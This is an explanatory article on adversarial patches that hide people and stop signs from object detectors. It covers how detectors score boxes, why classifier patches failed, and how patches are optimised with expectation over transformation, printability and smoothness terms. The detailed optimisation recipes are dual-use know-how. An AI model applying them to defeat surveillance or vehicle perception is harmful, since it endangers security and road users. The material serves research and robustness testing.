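# Adversarial patches that hide objects from detectors

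## How does a detector decide to report an object?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, limited to one region of an image, that an attacker has optimised to make a machine-learning model err. Object detectors are software that finds people, cars and other things in camera images. Patches used against them are usually meant to make the detector miss a person who carries or wears the pattern. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes an early demonstration with a printed square about 40 cm on each side. A popular detector missed the person holding the square but found the person standing without it.

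Object detection involves more than image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. A detector has to draw a box round each object and name its class, and the number of objects varies from picture to picture. Most detectors score a very large number of possible boxes, discard nearly all of them and report the rest. A patch hides a person by changing those scores.

### Candidate boxes and their scores

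Before a detector reports any objects, it scores a set of candidate boxes (also called priors, anchors or proposals). *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) represents each box as a list of numbers. Four give the box's centre, width and height. One is the objectness score, the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. The rest are class scores, one for each kind of object the detector can recognise.

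YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, is a one-stage detector, meaning that it produces all of these numbers in a single pass through the network. In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) describe how the network shrinks a 416 by 416 pixel image by a factor of 32, which leaves a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell has five anchors, which are preset box shapes obtained by clustering the boxes in the training data. That makes 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. For each box, the network outputs small corrections that shift it within its cell and resize it to fit. With twenty classes, the network outputs 25 numbers per box.

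Redmon and Farhadi train the objectness score to equal the probability that an object is present multiplied by how well the box fits it. A box that catches only a person's legs should therefore score lower than one round the whole body. The class scores are conditional: they give the probability of "person" or "dog" supposing that there is an object. Multiplying the two gives the confidence score, the number that decides whether the box survives:

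confidence score = objectness score × class probability

Later versions have many more candidate boxes. YOLOv3, the subject of *YOLO* (2022), has three grids (52 by 52, 26 by 26 and 13 by 13) with three anchors in each cell, which gives 10,647 boxes per image.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a region proposal network slides over a grid of image features and scores nine anchors at each position, in three sizes and three proportions. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels yields roughly 20,000 anchors. This network estimates only objectness, which is how likely an anchor is to contain an object of any known class rather than background. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 proposals. At test time, the system passes at most a few hundred of the highest-ranked proposals to a second network, which names the class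 and refines the box. The final confidence score is the second network's class probability, but a region whose proposals all rank too low in objectness never reaches that network.

In both designs, one object triggers many boxes, partly because of how the detector is trained. Ren and colleagues count an anchor as a correct hit if it overlaps a real object closely enough, so several neighbouring anchors can count as hits for the same object. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes overlap a typical object.

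### The threshold, overlap and duplicates

The first cut is simple. The detector discards every candidate box whose confidence score falls below a fixed confidence threshold.

That threshold has no natural value. Ultralytics, the company behind a widely used YOLO toolkit, sets it at 0.25 by default. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, which they chose based on their detector's performance on unpatched images. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for detectors that take a text prompt. The vision-language models in its comparison return a box with no score to threshold. A lower threshold catches more real objects but lets through more false alarms, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. Whether a patch hides an object also depends on the threshold. A patch that lowers a person's best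 score to 0.35 hides that person from a system with a threshold of 0.5, but not from one with a threshold of 0.25.

After this cut, several boxes usually remain on each object, and the detector has to identify the duplicates. It does this using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the second is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the first, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 square pixels, so their IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67.

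Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. The common version, which *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) calls the de facto method, is greedy. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU (typically 0.5), then moves on to the highest-scoring box that remains and repeats until none is left. In a worked example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 detections passed the score threshold in a picture with two faces, and NMS reduced them to 2, one on each face or within a couple of pixels of it.

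NMS can fail even without an attacker. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes how this happens in crowds, where two people can stand so close together that their boxes overlap heavily. If the rule deletes too many overlapping boxes, it removes the second person's box as a duplicate of the first, and if it deletes too few, one person keeps two boxes. Some newer detectors can skip NMS. For example, the detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) has one output path with NMS and one without.

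### Three boxes on one person

Suppose three candidate boxes, A, B and C, lie on the same person and each pair overlaps by more than the NMS limit. The confidence threshold is 0.5.

| Situation | Box A | Box B | Box C | Boxes that pass the threshold | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.47 | A and B | A |
| Only A's score falls | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.47 | B | B |
| All three below 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 | none | nothing |

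With no patch, the threshold removes C. NMS keeps A because it has the highest score and deletes B as a duplicate. The detector reports one person, with a score of 0.92.

If an attack lowers A's score to 0.30 and leaves the other boxes alone, the threshold removes A. But B was missing from the output only because A outranked it, so the detector now reports B instead. The output still contains one person, at 0.81 and in a slightly different position, and someone watching an alarm would notice no change. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason detectors are hard to fool, since erasing an object means pushing every candidate box that overlaps it below the threshold at once.

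In the last row, the attack has left every box's score below the threshold, so NMS has no boxes to choose from and the person is absent from the output. The scores did not have to fall close to zero, since at this threshold 0.41 hides a person as well as 0.01 would. At Ultralytics' default threshold of 0.25, however, A and B would both pass, NMS would keep B, and the detector would report the person.

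A real detector has far more than three boxes on a person. Many of them, like C, already score below the threshold, and the attack only has to avoid pushing them above it. It has to bring the scores of all the others below the threshold.

### Hiding, relabelling and inventing objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change a model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a sample that stays similar to the original but shifts the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. In the classic cases, the change is spread thinly over the whole image and people cannot see it. An adversarial patch can be visible, but it is confined to one region of the image. The attacker can give the pixels in that region any value and changes nothing outside it. Patches suit physical attacks because a person can carry a printed pattern but cannot adjust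 every pixel that a camera records.

Chow and colleagues distinguish three goals for an attack on a detector. A hiding attack, which they call object-vanishing, stops the detector from reporting an object. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes the class, so that in one of their examples a stop sign is labelled an umbrella. A fabrication attack makes the detector report objects that are not there. In their own attacks, which make faint changes to the whole image, hiding and fabrication use the same update rule except for one sign, which determines whether the attack lowers or raises objectness.

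An attack that lowers the confidence score for "person" can hide the person or only mislabel them, depending on which part of the score it reduces. Suppose box A's 0.92 comes from an objectness of 0.96 and a person probability of 0.96. Cutting the objectness to 0.31 lowers the score for "person" to 0.30 and lowers the score for every other class too. If the attack cuts the person probability to 0.31 instead, and the class probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to other classes. If 0.60 goes to "teddy bear", the box scores 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.58 for that class and passes the threshold, so the detector still reports a box around the person but labels it "teddy bear".

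When Thys and colleagues optimised a patch to lower the class score, the detector tended to report some other class. One patch optimised against the product of the class and objectness scores came to look like a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone did not have this problem. Whether a wrong label is good enough for an attacker depends on how the system uses it. An alarm that triggers only on "person" stays silent whether the detector mislabels a person or misses them, but a car that brakes for any obstacle would still brake for a person labelled as a teddy bear.

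An attacker can optimise a pattern for one photograph, but a person in front of a camera appears in a new image every moment. Researchers who study physical attacks therefore look for a universal patch, one pattern that works across many images, people and backgrounds.

The other is knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute its gradients, which give the direction and amount by which each score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit images and look at the output. NIST treats white-box access as a very strong assumption, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do. A common black-box method is to optimise the patch on a different model and rely on transfer, the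 effect of a patch on a model it was not optimised against.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers measure the damage by running the detector on test images in which people have marked the real objects. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) set out the usual definitions in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. A reported box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds a limit, typically 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives.

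If a test set contains 100 people and the detector reports 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its recall is 80% and its precision is about 89%. With a good hiding patch on every person, the detector might report only 20 boxes, all correct. Recall then falls to 20% while precision rises to 100%, so the attack would look like an improvement if precision were the only measure.

Other attacks affect a detector's scores differently. *TOG* (2020), an earlier paper on the attacks that Chow and colleagues evaluate, notes that hiding objects lowers recall, while mislabelling them lowers precision. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) adds that mislabelling an object counts as two errors. For example, a stop sign reported as an umbrella is both a missed stop sign and a false detection of an umbrella.

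Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) doesn't depend on a single threshold. To calculate it, researchers vary the threshold over its whole range, plot precision against recall for one class, and take the area under the curve. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP. A perfect detector has an AP of 1, which papers often write as 100.

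Because AP covers every threshold, it may not reflect how many people a detector misses at one threshold. If a person's score falls from 0.90 to 0.45, a system with a threshold of 0.5 misses that person, but AP still counts the detection at lower thresholds. AP will hardly change if few false alarms score above 0.45. Wu and colleagues report both AP and success rates, since a success rate is easier to interpret but depends on the chosen threshold.

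## Why did patches that fool classifiers fail against detectors?

The first well-known adversarial patch attacked image classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues describe a printed sticker that makes a classifier label any scene "toaster", whatever else it contains. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled their photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

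The sticker that fooled classifiers did not work on detectors. For about a year, researchers argued over whether any printed pattern could hide an object from a detector, and most of the argument was about stop signs.

### The toaster patch

Earlier attacks usually changed every pixel of a picture by a small amount. Brown and colleagues instead replaced one region of the picture completely. They define a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t), which takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result onto an image x at location l. The output is an ordinary image that they can feed to a classifier. The optimisation then looks for the patch p̂ that does best on average:

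p̂ = argmax over p of E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, "toaster", and Pr is the probability the classifier gives that class when the patch is in the image. E is the average over randomly drawn training images, locations and transformations. Because the background and position keep changing, the patch cannot depend on either, which makes it universal. Averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT), which comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017). The logarithm gives extra weight to cases where the patch is still failing, because raising the toaster probability from 1% to 10% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

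As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often than the patch did. They attribute the patch's success to how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient item. The optimised patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

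A sticker can change a classifier's answer from "banana" to "toaster" without weakening the evidence for the banana. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. If only two classes matter, and the raw scores are 8 for "banana" and 4.5 for "toaster", the banana gets 97%. If a sticker then raises the toaster's raw score to 12.6 and leaves the banana's at 8, the toaster gets 99% and the banana 1%.

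A detector labels individual boxes, and most boxes around the banana do not contain the patch. Brown and colleagues therefore expected a detector to label the patch itself a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the image.

*DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this by putting the toaster patch into a scene with several objects and running Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on the result. The detector still found and correctly labelled every object. This is consistent with the second half of the prediction, though the paper shows only an example scene, not a rate over a test set.

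### Many boxes on every object

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of targets. Faster R-CNN has about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than a patch made for a classifier can affect. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, since most of those regions lie on background. An attacker only has to eliminate the boxes on the object to be hidden, but there may be hundreds of them, and if any survive, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the strongest.

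Suppose 300 boxes on a banana would normally pass the threshold, and a patch has a 99% chance of pushing each one below it. If the boxes were independent, the chance of suppressing all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In practice they are not independent, because neighbouring boxes cover mostly the same pixels, so a pattern that suppresses one will often suppress the next. That helps the attacker, but an attack on a detector still needs a much higher success rate per box than an attack on a classifier needs per image.

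The toaster patch was also handicapped by its objective, which rewards a high toaster probability but has no term for the scores of boxes elsewhere in the image. We can therefore infer little from its failure about how well a patch optimised against a detector from the start would work. Liu and colleagues later built such a patch, which attacks a detector's boxes and labels together.

### The stop-sign dispute

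By then, a group at the University of Illinois had argued that physical attacks on detectors might not work at all. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images so that the YOLO detector would miss the signs. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres.

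One of Lu and colleagues' three methods, which changes the image in many small steps, reduced detection of the digital images to zero. When the images were printed, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from half a metre and 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. They concluded that a change of distance destroys the pattern, and that a car approaching such a sign would read it correctly in most frames.

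The experiment only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. At half a metre the attack cut detection by more than half. Coarser patterns, made to fool a traffic-sign classifier, also lowered YOLO's detection rate at 1.5 metres, from 30% for clean prints to 7%, though that test used only 30 signs. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues had computed each pattern for a single view of the sign, so it is not surprising that the patterns failed from other distances.

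Other researchers quickly made this point. Ian Goodfellow of Google, who wrote much of the early work on adversarial examples, told the news site Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, a frequent co-author of Goodfellow's, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design the pattern to work from several angles.

Within five days of the Illinois paper, OpenAI had made an image that kept fooling a classifier as its size and angle changed. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, started with an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labelled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% brought back the correct label. Athalye then optimised the picture over random rescalings, rotations and shifts, and the wrong label survived all of them. This answered the argument about distance and angle, but only for classifiers.

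In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern from photographs taken at different distances and angles, and simulated further changes. A road-sign classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

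But Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos without cropping them, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the paper's still images, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

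"Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs" gives several reasons why signs that fooled a classifier failed against detectors. The classifier was shown a tight crop of the sign, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels. This removes most of the effect of distance, because the sign fills the frame whether the car is near or far. A detector has to find its own boxes and never places them exactly, so the pattern's position and scale vary slightly from box to box. A detector also uses pixels from outside the box, such as the post and the street, and it works at a higher resolution, which probably means that more pixels have to change.

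Eykholt and colleagues' own data show that imprecise cropping weakened the attack but did not stop it. When they replaced the careful crops with roughly random ones that still contained most of the sign, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" labels fell to 70% on average, although the classifier still mislabeled the sign 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

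### Signs made for detectors

That changed in December 2017, partly through the work of the Illinois group. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) optimised a stop-sign pattern directly against Faster R-CNN, lowering the detector's stop-sign scores over frames from many videos. When Lu, Sibai and Fabry inserted the patterns digitally into video frames, the detector found almost none of the signs. One pattern reduced detections from 110 out of 110 to 1.

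Printing removed most of this effect. Faster R-CNN detected the same sign, once printed, in 121 of 185 frames (65%), compared with 109 of 187 (58%) for an ordinary sign nearby. Only the third and most extreme pattern clearly worked. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary one. These comparisons probably understate the patterns' effect, because the ordinary signs were 20 inches across instead of 30 and therefore harder to detect. Small stickers fooled the detector only occasionally, and only on distant signs. Lu and colleagues concluded that the box-prediction step acts as a natural defence, a much more modest position than the one they took in July.

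The same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed a video in which YOLOv2 noticed a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close. They withheld the method until the following summer. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, call it a disappearance attack, and its loss function deals with the many-boxes problem directly:

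loss = the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any grid cell

Their version of YOLOv2 has a grid of 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 candidate boxes. If the highest stop-sign probability among them is below the threshold, all the others are too. At each step, the optimiser therefore lowers the stop-sign probability of whichever box currently has the highest.

Early patterns also stopped working when the sign moved to a different part of the image, where other grid cells were responsible for detecting it. Placing and rotating the sign at random in each round of optimisation fixed this. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made the pattern smoother, so it worked from farther away.

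Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster covering the whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers placed above and below the word STOP. They started filming 30 feet away, continued until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They optimised both patterns against YOLOv2 only, so the Faster R-CNN results measure transfer to a different detector.

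| Pattern | Detector | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLOv2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues set YOLOv2 to keep any box scoring at least 0.1, which makes hiding an object difficult, while their copy of Faster R-CNN had a default threshold of 0.8. A sign that Faster R-CNN scored at 0.7 would therefore count as missed. The YOLOv2 figures are more convincing, although the experiment lacks a comparable rate for an unaltered sign.

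*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), published a few months earlier, attacked Faster R-CNN and did include a control. Its loss averages over all the region proposals that survive the detector's pruning, so the pattern has to work on all of them together. Because the pruning step has no usable gradient, Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage first, held the surviving proposals fixed while they adjusted the pattern, and then repeated the process. They applied EOT throughout and changed only the red part of the sign, leaving the white lettering readable.

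Two of Chen and colleagues' three patterns were designed to make the detector mislabel a stop sign, one as "person" and the other as "sports ball". In 15 indoor photographs taken from different distances and angles, the detector labelled the "person" sign as intended 87% of the time, and its top label was something other than "stop sign" 93% of the time. All three patterns failed at the steepest angle, 60 degrees, a distortion the team had not simulated.

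They then drove towards the printed signs in a car park, each with a real stop sign next to it. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in 1 frame out of 405, called it a person in 190 and reported nothing in the other 214. With the pattern that had no target class, it reported nothing in 361 of 367 frames and a bird in the other 6. So patterns designed to change a label often hid the sign altogether. This is probably because the attack lowered the stop-sign score in every frame but could not always raise another class above the threshold of 0.3.

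The pattern without a target class did not carry over well to six other detectors, which still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result from a drive towards a printed ShapeShifter sign. The attacked detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model on the same vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it at both distances.

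*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that nobody needs an optimised pattern to defeat a stop sign, because putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes far less skill, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a fair objection to the stop sign as a threat, but it doesn't change the technical result that a pattern can defeat all the boxes on an object if the optimisation takes all of them into account. Interest in sign attacks has continued, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) chose Eykholt and colleagues' method as one of three to try on commercial sign-recognition systems.

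### Why people are harder to hide than signs

A stop sign is an unusually easy object to attack. It is flat, has the same shape and colours everywhere, and nearly always stands at the side of a road. An attacker can transform one picture of a sign in various ways to get a fair sample of what a camera will see.

Thys and colleagues note that people vary in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, appear in all kinds of places, and look different from the front and from behind. An attacker can calculate exactly where a pattern will sit on a sign, but a body has no equivalent fixed spot. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised their patch on photographs of many different people instead of transforming a single image.

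An experiment by Lu and colleagues gives an idea of how much variety matters. They digitally altered videos of one person's motionless face to fool a face detector. A faint pattern hid the face in all 60 frames used to compute it, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. Only a much stronger pattern worked on new frames, where the detector found the face in 1 of 20.

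Patches for people are also limited by how little of the person they cover. Wu and colleagues observe that an attack on a stop sign can cover the whole object, whereas their patterns for people leave the face, hands and legs visible. The 40 cm square that Thys and colleagues printed would fill only about a fifth of a box 170 cm tall and 50 cm wide. Some candidate boxes fit mainly the head and shoulders, or the legs, and contain little or none of the pattern. If any one of these boxes scores above the threshold, the detector still reports a person.

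## How is a pattern optimised to lower a detector's score?

Engineers train a detector by showing it labelled images and adjusting its weights until its output is right. Thys and colleagues instead froze the weights of YOLOv2 and adjusted the pixels of a patch until the detector stopped finding people. The patch started as random values, so its final appearance came entirely from the optimisation.

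Most later attacks on person detectors use some version of this procedure. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues built their method on it in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025). *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes the same setup, in which the detector's weights stay fixed while the patch changes. The versions differ mainly in their loss, the number that the optimisation reduces.

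### One round of the optimisation

Thys and colleagues first ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and recorded where it drew its boxes. In each round, they pasted the current patch onto the centre of every box with small random changes, such as a rotation, and ran the detector on the patched photographs. They turned its scores for the people it still found into a loss that was higher when the detector was more confident. They then changed the patch slightly to reduce the loss before the next round.

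Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, shows which way to change each pixel. It works backwards from the loss, through the detector's layers and the patched photograph, to the patch. If making a pixel slightly redder would raise the loss, the optimiser makes it slightly less red. Wu and colleagues used a patch of 250 by 150 pixels with three colour values each, or 112,500 numbers to adjust, and one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. An attacker without the detector's weights cannot do this calculation.

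Every step between the patch and the loss needs a usable gradient. Pasting the patch into a photograph has one. If the patch shrinks so that one pixel of the photograph is the average of four patch pixels, each of the four receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient. The confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) have no usable gradient, because they either keep a box or discard it, and a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change the outcome. Attackers therefore calculate the loss from the scores the detector produces before these steps.

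The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. Thys and colleagues used the INRIA dataset, which mostly shows whole pedestrians. They avoided the larger COCO dataset because a "person" box there may contain only a hand, which makes it hard to put the patch in a consistent place. Wu and colleagues chose COCO for its variety of scenes and used 10,000 of its images containing people.

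### Averaging over random views

The random changes in each round are an application of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed for classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). For a hiding attack, the aim is to

minimise over p: E [ L(x, t(p)) ]

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph and t is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of brightness. L is the loss when the transformed patch t(p) is on the photograph, and E is the average over random photographs and transformations. Nobody can calculate this average exactly because there are endless possible views, so Athalye and colleagues draw new transformations at each step and use the gradient for that sample. Over many steps the sampling errors tend to cancel out.

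Suppose one patch lowers a person's score to 0.20 when the patch is upright but only to 0.90 when it is tilted by 15 degrees, and a second patch lowers it to 0.40 in both positions. An attacker who optimises only for the upright view would choose the first patch. EOT averages the score over both views, so it selects the second patch, which averages 0.40 against the first patch's 0.55. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second patch hides the person in both views.

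A patch can achieve a low average detection score and still fail in some views. If the detector's score is 0.05 in nine views and 0.95 in a tenth, the average is 0.14, far better than 0.40, but the detector still finds the person in the tenth view.

Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, changed its size, brightness and contrast at random, and added noise. Wu and colleagues also shifted and slanted the patch, and in some experiments warped it to imitate crumpled fabric. These changes approximate what a camera will see, and a patch may fail in views the attacker didn't sample. Thys and colleagues always pasted the patch at the centre of the box. When it failed on their test images, it was usually off the person's centre, and they blame the fixed position for these failures.

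Optimising a patch over more kinds of view probably weakens its effect in each one. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images to make a classifier give each one a wrong label they had chosen, which worked in an average of 96.4% of random views. When they instead coloured the surfaces of three-dimensional computer models, which the classifier might see from any side, the figure was 83.4%. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image. A patch can already take any colours, so the attacker cannot compensate by making a larger change.

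In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied random cropping, flips, small rotations and colour changes to their training photographs. The attack became weaker on YOLOv5, the detector they had optimised the patch against, as average precision (AP) rose from 13.39 to 18.47. It became stronger on detectors they had not used in the optimisation.

### Printable colours and smooth transitions

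Thys and colleagues' full loss has three terms:

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_obj measures how well the detector still finds people. The other two terms, which come from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, measure properties of the patch that affect how well a printer and a camera can reproduce it. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by experiment. These weights determine how much of the patch's ability to hide people the optimiser gives up to make the patch easier to print.

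L_nps is the non-printability score:

L_nps = Σ over patch pixels p of min over printable colours c of |p − c|

The printability term adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a list that a printer can produce. Suppose a printer had only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. A pixel of 0.95 would add 0.15 to the term, and the gradient would push it towards 0.8. A pixel of exactly 0.5 would add nothing. Without this term, the pattern could depend on a vivid colour that prints as a different one.

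L_tv is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ over i, j of √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

A pixel that differs by 0.3 from one neighbour and by 0.4 from the other adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the term. Uniform colour adds nothing, while random noise adds a large amount almost everywhere. Minimising the term therefore favours gradual colour changes over fine speckle, which a camera would blur.

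Wu and colleagues had another reason to use total variation. Their rendering step shrinks a detailed patch to fit the person, and some of the patch's pixels rarely affect the result. Those pixels receive almost no gradient from the detector, so they would keep their random starting colours. A small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes their colours more like those around them.

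The benefit of these terms is less clear. Bagley and colleagues optimised patches with and without total variation and found a negligible difference in digital tests. This is expected, because the term is meant for printed patches, and digital tests leave out most of the blur it guards against.

Thys and colleagues' patch, which was optimised with a non-printability score, brought YOLOv2's AP on INRIA down to 24.97. Bagley and colleagues made a patch by the same method without that score, and it brought AP down only to 44.60. This is surprising because, in a digital test, removing a restriction on colour should help the attacker if it has any effect. The comparison involves just one patch of each kind, so ordinary variation between runs may explain the difference. Bagley and colleagues left the score out of their own patches, which they displayed on a screen rather than printed.

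Bagley and colleagues argue that smoothness alone doesn't protect a pattern from changes in size. When a patch shrinks in the image, neighbouring colours mix and fine detail disappears. Their method groups the pixels into "superpixels", small areas of a single colour with hard edges, and optimises the edges as well as the colours. One patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.28 and another to 22.23, although they chose these two after trying many settings.

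*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes a smoothness term and a "validity" term that penalises impossible colours. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the total variation term has a lower limit of 0.1, so smoothing the patch beyond that point does not reduce the term further.

### Objectness, class score or their product

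Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the detection term, which respectively lowered the objectness score, the probability of the class "person", and the product of the two. They tested each patch on the INRIA test images, using the same random transformations as in the optimisation, and compared it with a patch of random noise.

To choose a confidence threshold, they plotted precision against recall for the unpatched images and took the point where the curve crosses the diagonal. This gave a threshold of 0.4. Recall at that threshold is the share of people that the detector still finds:

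| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower the product | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own output on the unpatched images as the correct answers, so the 100% in the top row is guaranteed and does not mean that the detector finds every pedestrian. People it missed in those images are left out of the count, while anything it mistook for a person, such as a lamp post, is included. The other rows show how much of the detector's original output remains with each patch. Huang and colleagues use the same convention, as do Bagley and colleagues, so AP for clean images is always 100 in their tests.

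A square of noise hides about 13% of people from the detector, probably in part because it covers some of the body. That share rises by 61 percentage points with a patch optimised to lower the objectness score, but by only about 10 points with one optimised to lower the class score.

Lowering the class score works less well, partly because the class probabilities add up to one. The optimiser can therefore lower the probability of "person" either by reducing the evidence for a person or by adding evidence for something else.

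Suppose a box has probabilities of 0.90 for "person", 0.06 for "teddy bear" and 0.01 for "umbrella". Under the usual softmax formula, a small increase in another class's raw score lowers the "person" probability in proportion to the product of the two classes' probabilities. That product is 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.054 for "teddy bear" and 0.009 for "umbrella", so "teddy bear" has six times the effect. If the patch moves the probabilities to 0.60 for "person" and 0.36 for "teddy bear", with "umbrella" still at 0.01, the products become 0.216 and 0.006, and "teddy bear" has 36 times the effect. Later changes to the patch therefore mostly raise the score of a class that had a small early lead over the other alternatives to "person", which probably explains Thys and colleagues' teddy-bear patch.

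Thys and colleagues point out that a patch that makes the detector classify a person as a "teddy bear" will work less well on models trained without that class. The objectness score does not compare classes, so the optimiser can lower it only by making the box look empty.

Minimising the product of objectness and class probability, which YOLOv2 compares with the threshold, worked less well than minimising objectness alone. This may be because of how the product's gradient divides between the two factors. When both are 0.96, a small cut in either reduces the product by the same amount. Once the class probability has fallen to 0.31, with objectness still 0.96, a small cut in objectness reduces the product by 0.31 times the cut, while the same cut in class probability reduces it by 0.96 times the cut. An optimiser that starts by lowering the class probability therefore tends to keep lowering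 it.

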